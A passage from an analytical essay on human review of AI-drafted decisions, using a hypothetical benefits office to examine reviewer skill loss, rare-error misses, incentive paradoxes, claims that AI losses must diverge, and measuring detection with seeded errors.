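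They rightly call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". The simulated people started with an average skill of 0.8 and delegated more when the AI was better than they were, so the starting value may partly explain why the collapse occurs near 0.85. It is also uncertain where real AI systems fall on this scale. Park and colleagues compared models' scores with human scores on four benchmarks and put GPT-4 at 0.86, which would mean the danger zone began in March 2023. But a high score on a medical licensing exam does not show how much of a doctor's work the model can do.

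#### What the model was fitted to

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from four earlier findings, including the Polish colonoscopy study and Bastani's experiment, using a single observed decline for each. For colonoscopy, they converted a relative fall of 21% over 12 weeks into a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. They acknowledge that fitting the model to these findings does not test it, because any decline can be converted into a rate this way.

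They also fitted the skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using 102 results from 15 countries. They used internet adoption in each country as a proxy for delegation. With three adjustable constants, the equation accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores.

This close fit is weak evidence about professional reviewers. PISA tests different teenagers each time, so a lower average does not mean that anyone has lost a skill. Internet access is also very different from delegating mathematics to a machine, and solving a problem is different from checking someone else's solution. The average across OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2003 and 2022, but 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic.

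The fit also did not use the delegation equation, so it does not test the feedback loop that produces the collapse. It does not test the prediction that recovery would be extremely slow, either. Park and colleagues see support for that prediction in Bastani's experiment because the students who received hints "recovered fully", but those students' scores had not fallen.

### A model with two outcomes

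Huang and Vishnoi use a similar feedback loop but derive their main results mathematically. With the same letters for skill, delegation and AI capability, their equations are:

rate of change of S = S(1 − S)[(1 − D)(1 − S) − ΔDS]

rate of change of D = κD(1 − D)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

Practice raises skill, and delegation lowers it at a rate that depends on Δ. The squared terms measure how far the person and the AI fall short of perfect performance. If the person falls further short than the AI, she delegates more, and κ determines how quickly she adjusts.

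In this model, almost everyone ends up in one of two states, either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. When a person is exactly as skilled as the AI, the boundary lies at:

D = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − A + ΔA)

If A is 0.5 and Δ is 2, this is one third. Someone with a skill of 0.5 will eventually become independent if she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks, but dependent if she starts at 36%. If the AI's capability rises to 0.8, she will become dependent in both cases, because a better AI lowers the boundary.

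People who become dependent on AI may at first do better work than they would have without it. Their results only later become worse than they would have been without AI, so an employer who looks at short-term performance would have no reason to intervene.

The extreme end states follow partly from the assumption that people learn nothing from work they delegate. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn by studying the AI's output, people in the dependent state keep some skill. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, their skill settles at half the AI's level. This version is closer to review, because a careful reviewer studies every draft.

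Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted their model to real data. They illustrate the method with made-up results for four periods and describe what would count against the model. For example, the boundary would be of little use if people's starting positions did not predict their later unaided performance, or if a more capable AI did not lower it.

The boundary may not apply to the benefits office at all. It arises because people choose how much to delegate and change their minds as they see the results. In the office, managers decide that the AI will draft every decision. When delegation is fixed, Huang and Vishnoi's model has only one long-run outcome:

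long-run skill = (1 − D) ÷ (1 − D + ΔD)

A reviewer can still choose how carefully to read, but neither model includes checking as a separate activity. In both, either the person or the AI does each task, and skill means the ability to do the task rather than to find errors in it.

### Practice without AI

The Decoder reports that after the Polish study, experts called for safeguards, including regular practice without AI. The US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly manually during quiet parts of a flight.

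Park and colleagues tested this remedy in their simulation, with an AI capability of 0.90. When people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, their skill ended at 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rule. That is 92% higher, but still well below the starting level of about 0.8. A 40% rule raised final skill only to 0.53.

In Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation, long-run skill depends heavily on the rate of forgetting. If the benefits office has its reviewers decide one case in five by hand, D is 0.8. Long-run skill would then be 0.11 with a Δ of 2, and 0.71 with a Δ of 0.1. Nobody has measured Δ for benefits reviewers, so the office cannot use the model to determine whether one case in five is enough.

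The effect on output is easier to estimate. In six hours, a reviewer can check 30 drafts or write nine decisions. If each of the six reviewers spent one day a week writing decisions, the office would handle about 155 cases a day instead of 180. It would need a seventh reviewer to make up the difference. Adding one could be reasonable, because the office would also keep people who can do the work when the AI system fails.

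There is little evidence from people. Bastani's students kept their scores when they had to work out the answers themselves, which suggests that practice helps learners. But the Polish doctors kept performing examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Either the fall had another cause, such as different patients, or that amount of unassisted work did not prevent it.

Practice also has to match the reviewer's problem. Writing decisions by hand should maintain her knowledge of the rules, but it may not help much if she knows the rules and trusts the AI too much. She might benefit more from checking drafts with planted errors and learning which ones she missed. If Naito is right about adaptation, some of the practice material should be written by people, because AI-written material would add to the exposure that causes the adaptation.

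### Task rotation

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff to protect their attention and training them to recognise fatigue. This recommendation does not come from a trial. Rotation within a day could plausibly reduce fatigue, since an hour of phone calls to applicants would interrupt a long run of drafts.

Any other benefit of moving reviewers to different work depends on the new task. A reviewer who moves from AI-written housing decisions to AI-written disability decisions gets some variety, but she still reads AI text all day and decides nothing from scratch. If she interviews applicants or handles appeals instead, she practises judging evidence and sees cases in which the AI was wrong. Appeals may be especially useful because they could correct excessive trust in the AI as well as maintain skill.

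Frequent rotation also has a drawback, because a reviewer who moves to a different benefit every month may never learn any benefit's rules well enough to notice a subtle mistake. The office could avoid this by keeping each reviewer on one benefit and rotating her between drafts, interviews and appeals.

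## Does a more accurate AI make human review safer?

Suppose the benefits office replaces its drafting system with one that gets 0.5% of drafts wrong instead of 2%. At 180 drafts a day, reviewers would receive an average of 0.9 wrong drafts instead of 3.6. If they still recognise 80% of them, 0.18 wrong decisions would pass each day, down from 0.72.

The office would lose this gain only if its reviewers became much worse at detecting errors. When they examine every draft and correct every error they recognise, the share of drafts that become wrong decisions is e · (1 − d). This share was 0.4% with the old system, and it would return to 0.4% with the new one only if the detection rate fell from 80% to 20%. If the AI's error rate fell below 0.4%, the office would make fewer mistakes than it did with the old system even if nobody read the drafts.

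Reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it becomes more accurate, even if they are rested and have lost no skill. People often miss things that rarely appear, and careful checking has less benefit when there are fewer errors to find.

### Why people miss rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target in a long series of displays and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

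Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed more of the same cancers when 1% of cases had cancer than when 50% did. The readers in the 1% group believed they were assessing real patients, while those in the 50% group knew they were in an experiment, but that difference should have made the 1% group more careful.

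How often each kind of error occurs may matter, as well as the total error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the benefits office, 2% of drafts may contain an error, while only one in 1,000 misapplies the rule for part-time workers.

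*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations), but they did not become clearly worse at telling targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

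Reviewers are partly right to demand more evidence before objecting when errors are rarer. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the earlier formula raises the threshold for objecting from 4.9 at a 2% error rate to 19.9 at 0.5%. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.1 who followed the formula would catch 62% of wrong drafts at the higher error rate and 36% at the lower one. The office would still be better off with the more accurate system, because missed errors would fall from 1.36 to 0.57 a day and false alarms from about six to about one. Rarer errors make review less safe only if reviewers overreact to the rarity or if volume grows.

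It is uncertain whether reviewers of text would react like people searching pictures. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because this reminded them how rare targets were. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without such feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count borderline cases as part of the rare category. A benefits reviewer who seldom hears whether she was right might start objecting to trivial flaws. Feedback may help reviewers learn what errors look like, but immediate feedback on every draft could make them slower to object.

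Inattention may be another part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, asking reviewers to object more readily won't be enough, because a reviewer who is thinking about something else won't suspect an error.

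In earlier research on simulated cancer screening, where cancers were rare, computer marks improved the search when they were correct and harmed it when they were wrong. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that participants missed fewer cancers if they searched the image before seeing the marks, with no increase in false alarms. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help in the heart-sound experiment, perhaps because the AI gave a complete answer that participants could adopt, whereas Kunar's marks only showed where to look.

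### What careful checking is worth to the reviewer

Suppose a freelance reviewer earns a bonus for each error she catches and nothing else, and a careful check costs her effort worth $5. She catches an error in a share e · d of her checks, so checking is worthwhile for her only if:

bonus · e · d ≥ cost of effort

With a detection rate of 80% and an error rate of 2%, the bonus must be at least $5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = $312.50. At an error rate of 0.1%, it must be at least $6,250.

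The employer pays the larger bonus less often, so the average payment is $5 per check in both cases. But a reviewer who does 30 checks a day will earn a bonus about every two working days at the higher error rate and about every 42 at the lower one. Most people would want extra money to accept such an irregular income. Someone also has to confirm that each error the reviewer reports is real.

Paying for correct final decisions costs far more, because the reviewer collects the payment whenever the AI was right, whether or not she checked. Careful checking raises the chance of a correct decision by only e · d, so the payment per correct decision must still be $312.50 or $6,250, and the employer now pays it for almost every draft.

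Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it may lead a rational manager to delay adopting a better AI, use it without effective review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalised the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct final outputs, the average payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. Under more complicated formulas based on the same information, the payment still grows without limit as e approaches zero, but the minimum required may grow much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/e. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, this minimum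 rises by a factor of about 1.8 when the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, compared with 20 under proportional pay. The minimum is only a lower bound, so the actual payment could be higher.

The theory assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, but a salaried caseworker may check carefully because she doesn't want a family to lose its income. Still, some evidence suggests that incentives and effort matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the prevalence effect. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right 75% of the time stayed more alert. The recruiters with the better AI could have been saving effort rationally or trusting it too much.

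### When review is worth its cost

By the same formula, a check prevents H · e · d of harm on average, so it is worth doing if that exceeds its cost. If a reviewer in the benefits office costs €30 an hour (an invented figure), a 12-minute check costs €6.

| Error rate | Harm prevented per check at €1,000 per error | Harm prevented per check at €100,000 per error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €16 | €1,600 |
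| 0.5% | €4 | €400 |
| 0.1% | €0.80 | €80 |

If each error costs €1,000, the check is not worth doing when the error rate is below 0.75%. False alarms reduce its value further. A reviewer who skips checks that are not worth doing avoids work the organisation should not have been paying for.

If each error does €100,000 of harm, the check is worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.1%. The paradox is most harmful in cases like this, where the organisation needs a careful reviewer but the reviewer has little to gain from being careful. A bonus equal to the harm she prevented would align her interest with the organisation's, but few employers could pay €100,000 for each error caught.

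### Audits and pay for effort

Auditing a random sample of decisions does not solve the problem. If the employer checks one decision in ten and pays the reviewer only for the correct ones in that sample, each payment must be ten times as large, so the average cost stays the same. Like the reviewer, the auditor finds almost no errors.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for catching errors that the employer has planted. If 5% of drafts contain a planted error, a bonus of $5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = $125 is enough, however accurate the AI becomes. Planting errors would also make errors more frequent, but the method works only if reviewers can't tell drafts with planted errors from real drafts.

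An employer could instead pay for effort. Holstein and colleagues, who designed the targeted bonus described earlier, point out that effort is hard to observe and varies between people and tasks. The office could record whether a reviewer opened the payslips, but a reviewer paid to open them may not read them.

Making checks easier may be more practical. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Cachon's advice that anything speeding up inspection will improve results. If page references cut the effort of a check to a quarter without lowering detection, they would fully offset a fall in the error rate to a quarter of its previous level.

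Predictable errors help for the same reason. Suppose 0.5% of drafts are wrong, but 80% of the errors are in the tenth of drafts that are for applicants with several employers. The error rate in that group is 4%, and the bonus needed is $156.25, compared with $1,250 if the errors were spread evenly across all drafts. An AI whose errors are concentrated in a known group of cases can therefore be easier to supervise than an equally accurate one whose errors could be anywhere.

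An employer may also stop requiring careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, an economic model of jobs in general, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier. Workers then need higher pay to aim for excellence, and some firms switch to low-paid jobs that demand little effort, even where careful work would create more value overall. Applied to human review, this would mean keeping reviewers on the payroll but expecting only their signatures.

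### How a better AI can make results worse

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. She weighs her chance of success against her effort, but her employer loses more than she does when she fails.

Suppose a person succeeds at a task 75% of the time, success is worth €14 more to her than failure, and doing the task herself costs her €1 in effort. She is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, doing the task herself gains her €14 × 0.10 = €1.40, so she does it. If the AI improves to 70%, the gain falls to €0.70, which is less than the €1 of effort, so she hands the task to the AI. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%.

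The switch is sudden, because handing over the task becomes the better choice as soon as the gain drops below €1. The harm in this example ends once the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time, because the employer is then better off than when she worked alone. In the full model, workers who are good at checking can improve results even with a weaker AI, because they correct some of its errors.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on radiologists. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts' diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8% of cases, and the clinician using the AI did so in 39.5%, in about two-thirds of the usual time. In the model's terms, the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. Because these figures come from one person and a few dozen cases, they illustrate the method but do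 not test the theory.

In the model, rewarding observable checking leads more workers to check and fewer to hand over tasks blindly. The model also predicts that workers who overestimate the AI will delegate too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's capability affect their effort, and so help determine whether a better AI improves the joint result.

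In the benefits office, the AI drafts everything and a reviewer can choose only how carefully to check, so the final error rate is easier to predict. If she never turns a correct draft into a wrong one, that rate can't exceed the AI's own, however little she checks.

### The same share, four times the number

Now suppose the office uses the better system for all 720 drafts it handles each day across its four benefits. Its six reviewers have three minutes for each draft, and they catch only 20% of the wrong ones because they are hurried and errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5%, an average of 3.6 drafts a day are wrong and 2.88 of them pass review. That is 0.4% of decisions, the same share as in the original case, but four times as many wrong decisions.

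Whether the public is worse off depends on what previously happened to the other 540 cases. If clerks decided them by hand and got more than 0.4% wrong, they made more than 2.16 errors a day, so the new arrangement causes fewer errors in total. If nobody handled those cases before, the new arrangement adds 2.16 errors and 537.84 correct decisions a day.

Naito illustrates the same problem with drug approval. A regulator that receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves 0.1% of them lets one harmful drug through each year. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%, ten harmful drugs get through each year. Naito argues that societies judge fields where failures cause large losses by the number of disasters, not their rate.

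The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on assuming that applications grow a hundredfold while the error rate falls only tenfold. If the error rate also fell a hundredfold, the number of harmful approvals would stay at one. New drugs are also an odd example, because they need trials on patients, and Naito argues elsewhere in the preprint that such physical work slows the growth of output.

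### Must the loss grow without limit?

Naito makes the stronger claim that expected loss must grow without limit because an AI's error rate can never be zero, but this does not follow. If r is the share of outputs that end as wrong decisions, the expected loss is V · r · H. If r equals 0.72 ÷ V, it is always greater than zero, but an average of 0.72 errors pass each day whether the office handles 180 drafts or 18 million, so expected loss stays at 0.72 · H.

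The table assumes that the number of drafts starts at 180 a day and doubles every year for ten years, reaching 184,320 a day. No single benefits office would have that many cases, which is a reason not to take unlimited growth literally.

| Yearly change in the share of wrong decisions, from 0.4% | Wrong decisions per day after ten years |
|---|---|
| Falls by two-thirds | 0.01 |
| Halves | 0.72 |
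| Falls by one-third | 12.8 |
| Halves, but never drops below 0.01% | 18.4 |

The loss diverges only if volume grows without limit and the share of wrong decisions falls more slowly than volume grows. Naito says that volume grows nonlinearly while the error rate only approaches zero asymptotically. This does not establish the second condition, because an error rate that halves every year also approaches zero asymptotically. Naito's preprint counts show output growing in several fields, but Naito does not measure how fast the error rate falls.

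Naito also argues that reviewers trust a better AI more, so the joint error rate may not fall with the AI's. Greater trust could slow the fall, but it can't by itself create a permanent floor on the joint error rate, because reviewers who trust the AI completely make no more errors than it does. A floor would need another cause, such as reviewers who keep changing correct drafts into wrong ones.

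Naito's point about the size of losses is harder to dismiss. Thousands of mistakes from one fault may do much more damage than the same number of unrelated ones, and an average error rate does not capture this.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Naito relies on a 2024 theorem by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli to show that the error rate can never reach zero. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct answer, and prove that no language model can learn all computable functions, the tasks that some program could in principle do.

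Such a proof relies on a diagonal argument. We list all the models in some family, number the possible questions, and define a task in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. If the list repeats each model infinitely often, every model gets infinitely many wrong.

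The theorem does not show how often a model errs on the questions people ask. A model that erred only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only six in the first million questions. The proof also uses a task constructed to make the models fail, while a benefits office has a limited set of rules. For any finite set of questions with fixed answers, a table of those answers would make no errors.

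Missing information is a better reason to expect a floor on the error rate in the fields Naito has in mind. If the file lacks the decisive fact in 0.3% of cases, a more capable model that reads only the file may still get some of them wrong. A person who reads only the file has the same problem, and either would need to ask the applicant.

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but that common tests discourage abstaining by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

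However, abstaining creates more work for people. If the office's AI declined to draft 10% of the 720 daily decisions, people would have to write 72 by hand. At 40 minutes each, this would take 48 hours a day, but the office's reviewers have only 36 hours in total. Abstaining is also useful only if the cases the model declines are the ones it would be likely to get wrong.

### People make mistakes too

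Naito calls the comparison with human error the most powerful objection to the argument. Doctors and judges also make fatal mistakes, so if an AI makes fewer, handing decisions to it should reduce the loss.

Human error rates can be high. *The message matters* cites an estimate that first screenings miss 20% to 40% of breast cancers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that experts with doctorates correctly answer only about 65% of the questions on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. But neither figure measures how often caseworkers wrongly refuse benefits, and exam scores provide little evidence of how people perform with real files.

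Naito replies that developers usually measure an AI's errors on standard test sets, and the AI may do worse on real cases with missing information. This is a good reason to test AI systems on real cases. But where nobody can establish the right answer, the human error rate is just as uncertain, so Naito's point is no reason to prefer people.

Naito also replies that working with AI changes how many errors people make. If it makes reviewers worse, an organisation can't assume they will perform as well as they did before, but this weakens the case for relying on review more than the case for the AI. Naito adds that a lower AI error rate would not settle who is legally liable. That is true, but establishing who is liable for a doctor's mistake does not undo the harm to the patient.

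When an AI is very accurate, reviewers can also introduce as many errors as they prevent. With 720 drafts a day and an error rate of 0.5%, reviewers who recognise 20% of errors prevent 0.72 wrong decisions a day. If they also turn one in 1,000 of the sound drafts into a wrong decision, they add about 0.72. The review then has no net benefit, even before counting its cost.

The strongest reason to keep people involved may be that their mistakes are more varied. Twenty clerks who each misunderstand a different rule cause scattered errors, while an AI system that misunderstands one rule repeats the same error across cases. An organisation that fears a large disaster might reasonably prefer people even if they make more mistakes on average. To decide, it would need to know both how many errors the AI makes and how similar they are.

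### Will high-loss use contract?

Naito concludes from the claim that losses diverge that, as AI becomes more capable, organisations will use it less as an autonomous decision-maker in high-loss fields. Institutions would eventually exclude it from the fields with the greatest possible losses, such as life-and-death medical judgments and nuclear reactor design. Naito presents this as a logical consequence of the model, not a forecast.

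Without divergence, the conclusion loses its main support. Naito also assumes that decision-makers only minimise loss, although they care about benefits too. A hospital could avoid all AI errors by not using AI, but it would also lose the patients whom the AI would have saved.

As an AI's error rate falls, review becomes harder to justify, but using the AI without review also becomes less risky. The economics of checking therefore suggests that, for a fixed volume of work and a fixed harm per error, a sufficiently accurate AI eventually becomes worth using alone. An organisation might avoid the AI temporarily, while its errors are too harmful to accept and careful review is too expensive, then adopt it once accuracy improves further.

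Naito cites the EU AI Act's restrictions and the testing requirements for medical AI as signs that contraction has begun. These rules set conditions on use, but they aren't evidence that use falls as capability grows. The EU has also since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Naito acknowledges that most organisations respond to risk by adding supervision instead of limiting output.

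Nevada's appeals office and Penda Health's clinics use AI to help with decisions that have serious consequences, but a person still decides in both, so neither contradicts a prediction about autonomous use. Researchers could test that prediction by tracking the share of decisions in a high-loss field that take effect without human approval as AI systems improve. They would also have to count approvals that take a second or two, because an organisation could let its AI decide in practice and still report a human signature on every decision.

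## How could reviewers' decline and recovery be measured?

The benefits office can't plan its staffing sensibly until it knows how fast its reviewers' detection rate falls and recovers. Naito predicts a decline but leaves its size to future research.

The office would need four numbers. The starting rate is the reviewers' detection rate before they start working with AI output, and the floor is the level at which it stops falling. The degradation rate (λ) is how fast detection falls toward the floor while they review AI output. The recovery rate (ρ, which stood for a correlation earlier) is how fast detection returns to the starting rate while they do other work.

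### An illustrative model

This equation is an invented illustration of how the four numbers fit together, and nobody has tested it on real reviewers:

rate of change of d = −λx(d − floor) + ρ(1 − x)(start − d)

Here d is the detection rate and x is the share of working time that a reviewer spends on AI output. The first term lowers d towards its floor, and the second raises it back towards its starting value.

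Suppose the start is 0.80, the floor is 0.30, λ is 0.02 per working day and ρ is 0.05. A reviewer who did nothing but check AI output would cover half the distance to the floor in about 35 working days. If she then stopped completely, she would regain half of what she had lost in about 14. At any fixed x, her detection rate settles where the two parts balance:

| Share of time on AI output (x) | Long-run detection rate | Working days to get halfway there |
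|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 16 |

The office's reviewers spend six hours of a 7.5-hour day, or 80%, checking drafts. At a detection rate of 0.49, they would miss about 1.8 of the 3.6 wrong drafts that arrive each day, instead of 0.72. If each reviewer spent only half her day on drafts, they would miss about 1.2, but the office would need ten reviewers instead of six to check all 180 drafts.

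The model leaves out a lot, including fatigue within a day. It treats an hour of phone calls and an hour of writing decisions as equally restorative. It also assumes that a reviewer can never get better than she was at the start, although people learn on the job.

### Why the study needs time away from AI

If every reviewer in a study works on AI output all the time, x is 1 and the recovery part of the equation is always zero. The results would look the same whether reviewers recover in a week or never, so such a study can't estimate ρ.

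A constant mix of AI review and other work is not enough to measure recovery either. With x fixed at 0.8, the numbers above produce a curve that falls from 0.80 towards 0.49. A reviewer with a floor of 0.49, a λ of 0.0325 and no ability to recover would produce exactly the same curve. The two would differ only after AI review stopped. After 20 working days without it, the first reviewer would have recovered to about 0.69, while the second would still be at 0.49.

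Park and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their model of skill loss. They could not estimate its learning rate from the average mathematics scores of OECD countries, but they could by comparing 15 countries where internet use had spread at different speeds. An office can create similar variation by giving reviewers different amounts of AI work and then changing the amounts.

An office that has used AI for two years can't go back and measure its reviewers' starting rate. It could instead test new recruits or people returning from long leave, but recruits know less about the rules, and people back from leave may be out of practice at the whole job.

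### Planting known errors

The office could measure its detection rate with seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real outputs. This could work as follows:

1. Experienced staff choose closed cases in which they are confident of the right decision and remove the applicants' personal details. They prepare a sound draft for some and a draft with one error for others.
2. A program places these test drafts at random among the day's real ones, in the same layout.
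3. The reviewer approves or rejects each draft as usual and marks the passage she objects to. Rejecting a seeded draft counts as a hit only if she marks the planted error.
4. The program records her answer and stops the test draft before anyone can send a letter.
5. At the end of the period, the office calculates the hit rate from the drafts with errors and the false-alarm rate from the sound ones.

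Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They could not calculate false-alarm rates, because the system recorded only how many bags screeners rejected, and many rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. The sound test drafts in step 1 would avoid this problem.

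Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for testing them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong without any warning. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Errors planted to test reviewers should therefore be silent, because the office would learn little from an obviously broken draft.

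*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for being mostly either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Seeded errors are artificial too, but a reviewer encounters them while handling her usual workload of real applications.

### How many seeds?

To compare the detection rate in two periods, the office can use a standard formula:

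seeds per period ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of reporting one that did not happen. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 290 seeds in each period, and a fall from 80% to 60% requires about 79.

If the office handles 720 drafts a day and plants errors in 1% of them, it has 7.2 planted errors a day and needs 40 working days per period. With 180 drafts a day, it would need 161. Each planted error takes 12 minutes of careful checking, so 7.2 of them take nearly an hour and a half of reviewers' time a day, and the sound test drafts take additional time.

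The detection rate can change during a 40-day measurement. With the invented rates above and 80% of time on AI drafts, detection would drop from 80% to about 60% in the first 40 days and average 68% over that period. An office that used this average as its baseline would miss much of the decline. It should measure the baseline before the AI arrives, and afterwards fit a curve to the date and result of each seed instead of comparing two averages.

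#### Answers from the same person

The formula assumes that each answer is independent, but a reviewer who misses one seed is more likely than her colleagues to miss the next. If each reviewer sees m seeds and r is the correlation between answers from the same person, the number of seeds needed rises by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) · r

Suppose 24 reviewers share the 290 seeds, about 12 each, and r is 0.05. The factor is 1.55, so the study needs about 450 seeds and enough extra reviewers to keep each at about 12. With only the original 24 reviewers, each must see 29 seeds, and the total rises to about 700, or 97 working days. An office interested only in its own staff can do better by comparing each reviewer with herself, because lasting differences between reviewers cancel out and only differences in how much they change matter.

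#### Scores for individuals

Measuring one person reliably takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average.

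A benefits reviewer who checks 30 drafts a day, 1% of them seeded, would need 333 working days to see 100 seeded drafts and almost three years to see 214. Her score after a month would be based on about six seeded drafts, so if a manager used it to rank staff, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

### Making seeds realistic

Screeners sometimes recognise a projected threat because it looks artificial. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic.

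Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores were still meaningful by comparing them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Projected threats were therefore useful for comparing screeners and tracking changes over time, but they overstated how many real threats screeners would catch. Seeded drafts could easily overstate reviewers' performance in the same way.

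Yin and colleagues, who proposed bonuses for catching planted errors, describe two ways to create the errors. The employer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. It can also reuse old AI errors that people corrected, which are genuine but limited in supply. The researchers recommend mixing the two.

Another drawback of using old errors is that reviewers caught all of them. A test built only from these errors will be too easy because it leaves out the ones every reviewer missed. The office could add errors that came to light in another way, for example when an applicant won an appeal.

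Repeated seeds also become easier. At the airport, the average hit rate on projected threats rose over the four years. The number of projected threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 also rose, from 93 to 189, because so many screeners scored near the top that the test could barely distinguish between them. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. If reviewers get 10 points worse at finding real errors but 10 points better at recognising old seeds, the office will see no change, so it should never show a reviewer the same seed twice.

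The office should also keep the difficulty of the seeds constant. As the AI improves, the errors it still makes may be harder to find, and reviewers whose skill has not changed will catch a smaller share of them. Seeds of fixed difficulty track changes in the reviewers' skill, and a separate set based on the AI's recent errors would show how well they catch the current system's errors.

### What seeding does to the work

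Planting errors makes errors more common, which probably makes reviewers more ready to object. Airports typically project images of threats onto the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags, partly to keep screeners expecting them. If the office's AI gets 0.5% of drafts wrong, planting errors in another 1% triples the share of wrong drafts. Reviewers might then catch 70% of errors during the study and fewer after it ends. To compare two periods, the office has to plant errors at the same rate in both.

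Feedback also changes how reviewers work. A reviewer who learns immediately that she missed a seeded error may look harder for errors of that kind. This is good for applicants, but it means the office is measuring reviewers under training. To measure how they perform without feedback, it has to withhold the results until the period ends. Immediate feedback can also create a false sense of security. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told by the system that a bag contains no projected threat may assume it contains no threat at all.

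For the tests to be fair, reviewers should know that their detection is being monitored, as the airport screeners did, though not which drafts are seeded. Secret tests would damage trust if reviewers found out, and they probably would. Yin and colleagues ask employers who use planted errors to pay fairly, explain their policies and respect workers' autonomy. Each reviewer also sees so few seeds that an individual score is mostly chance, so the office should use the results to learn about the team rather than to punish anyone.

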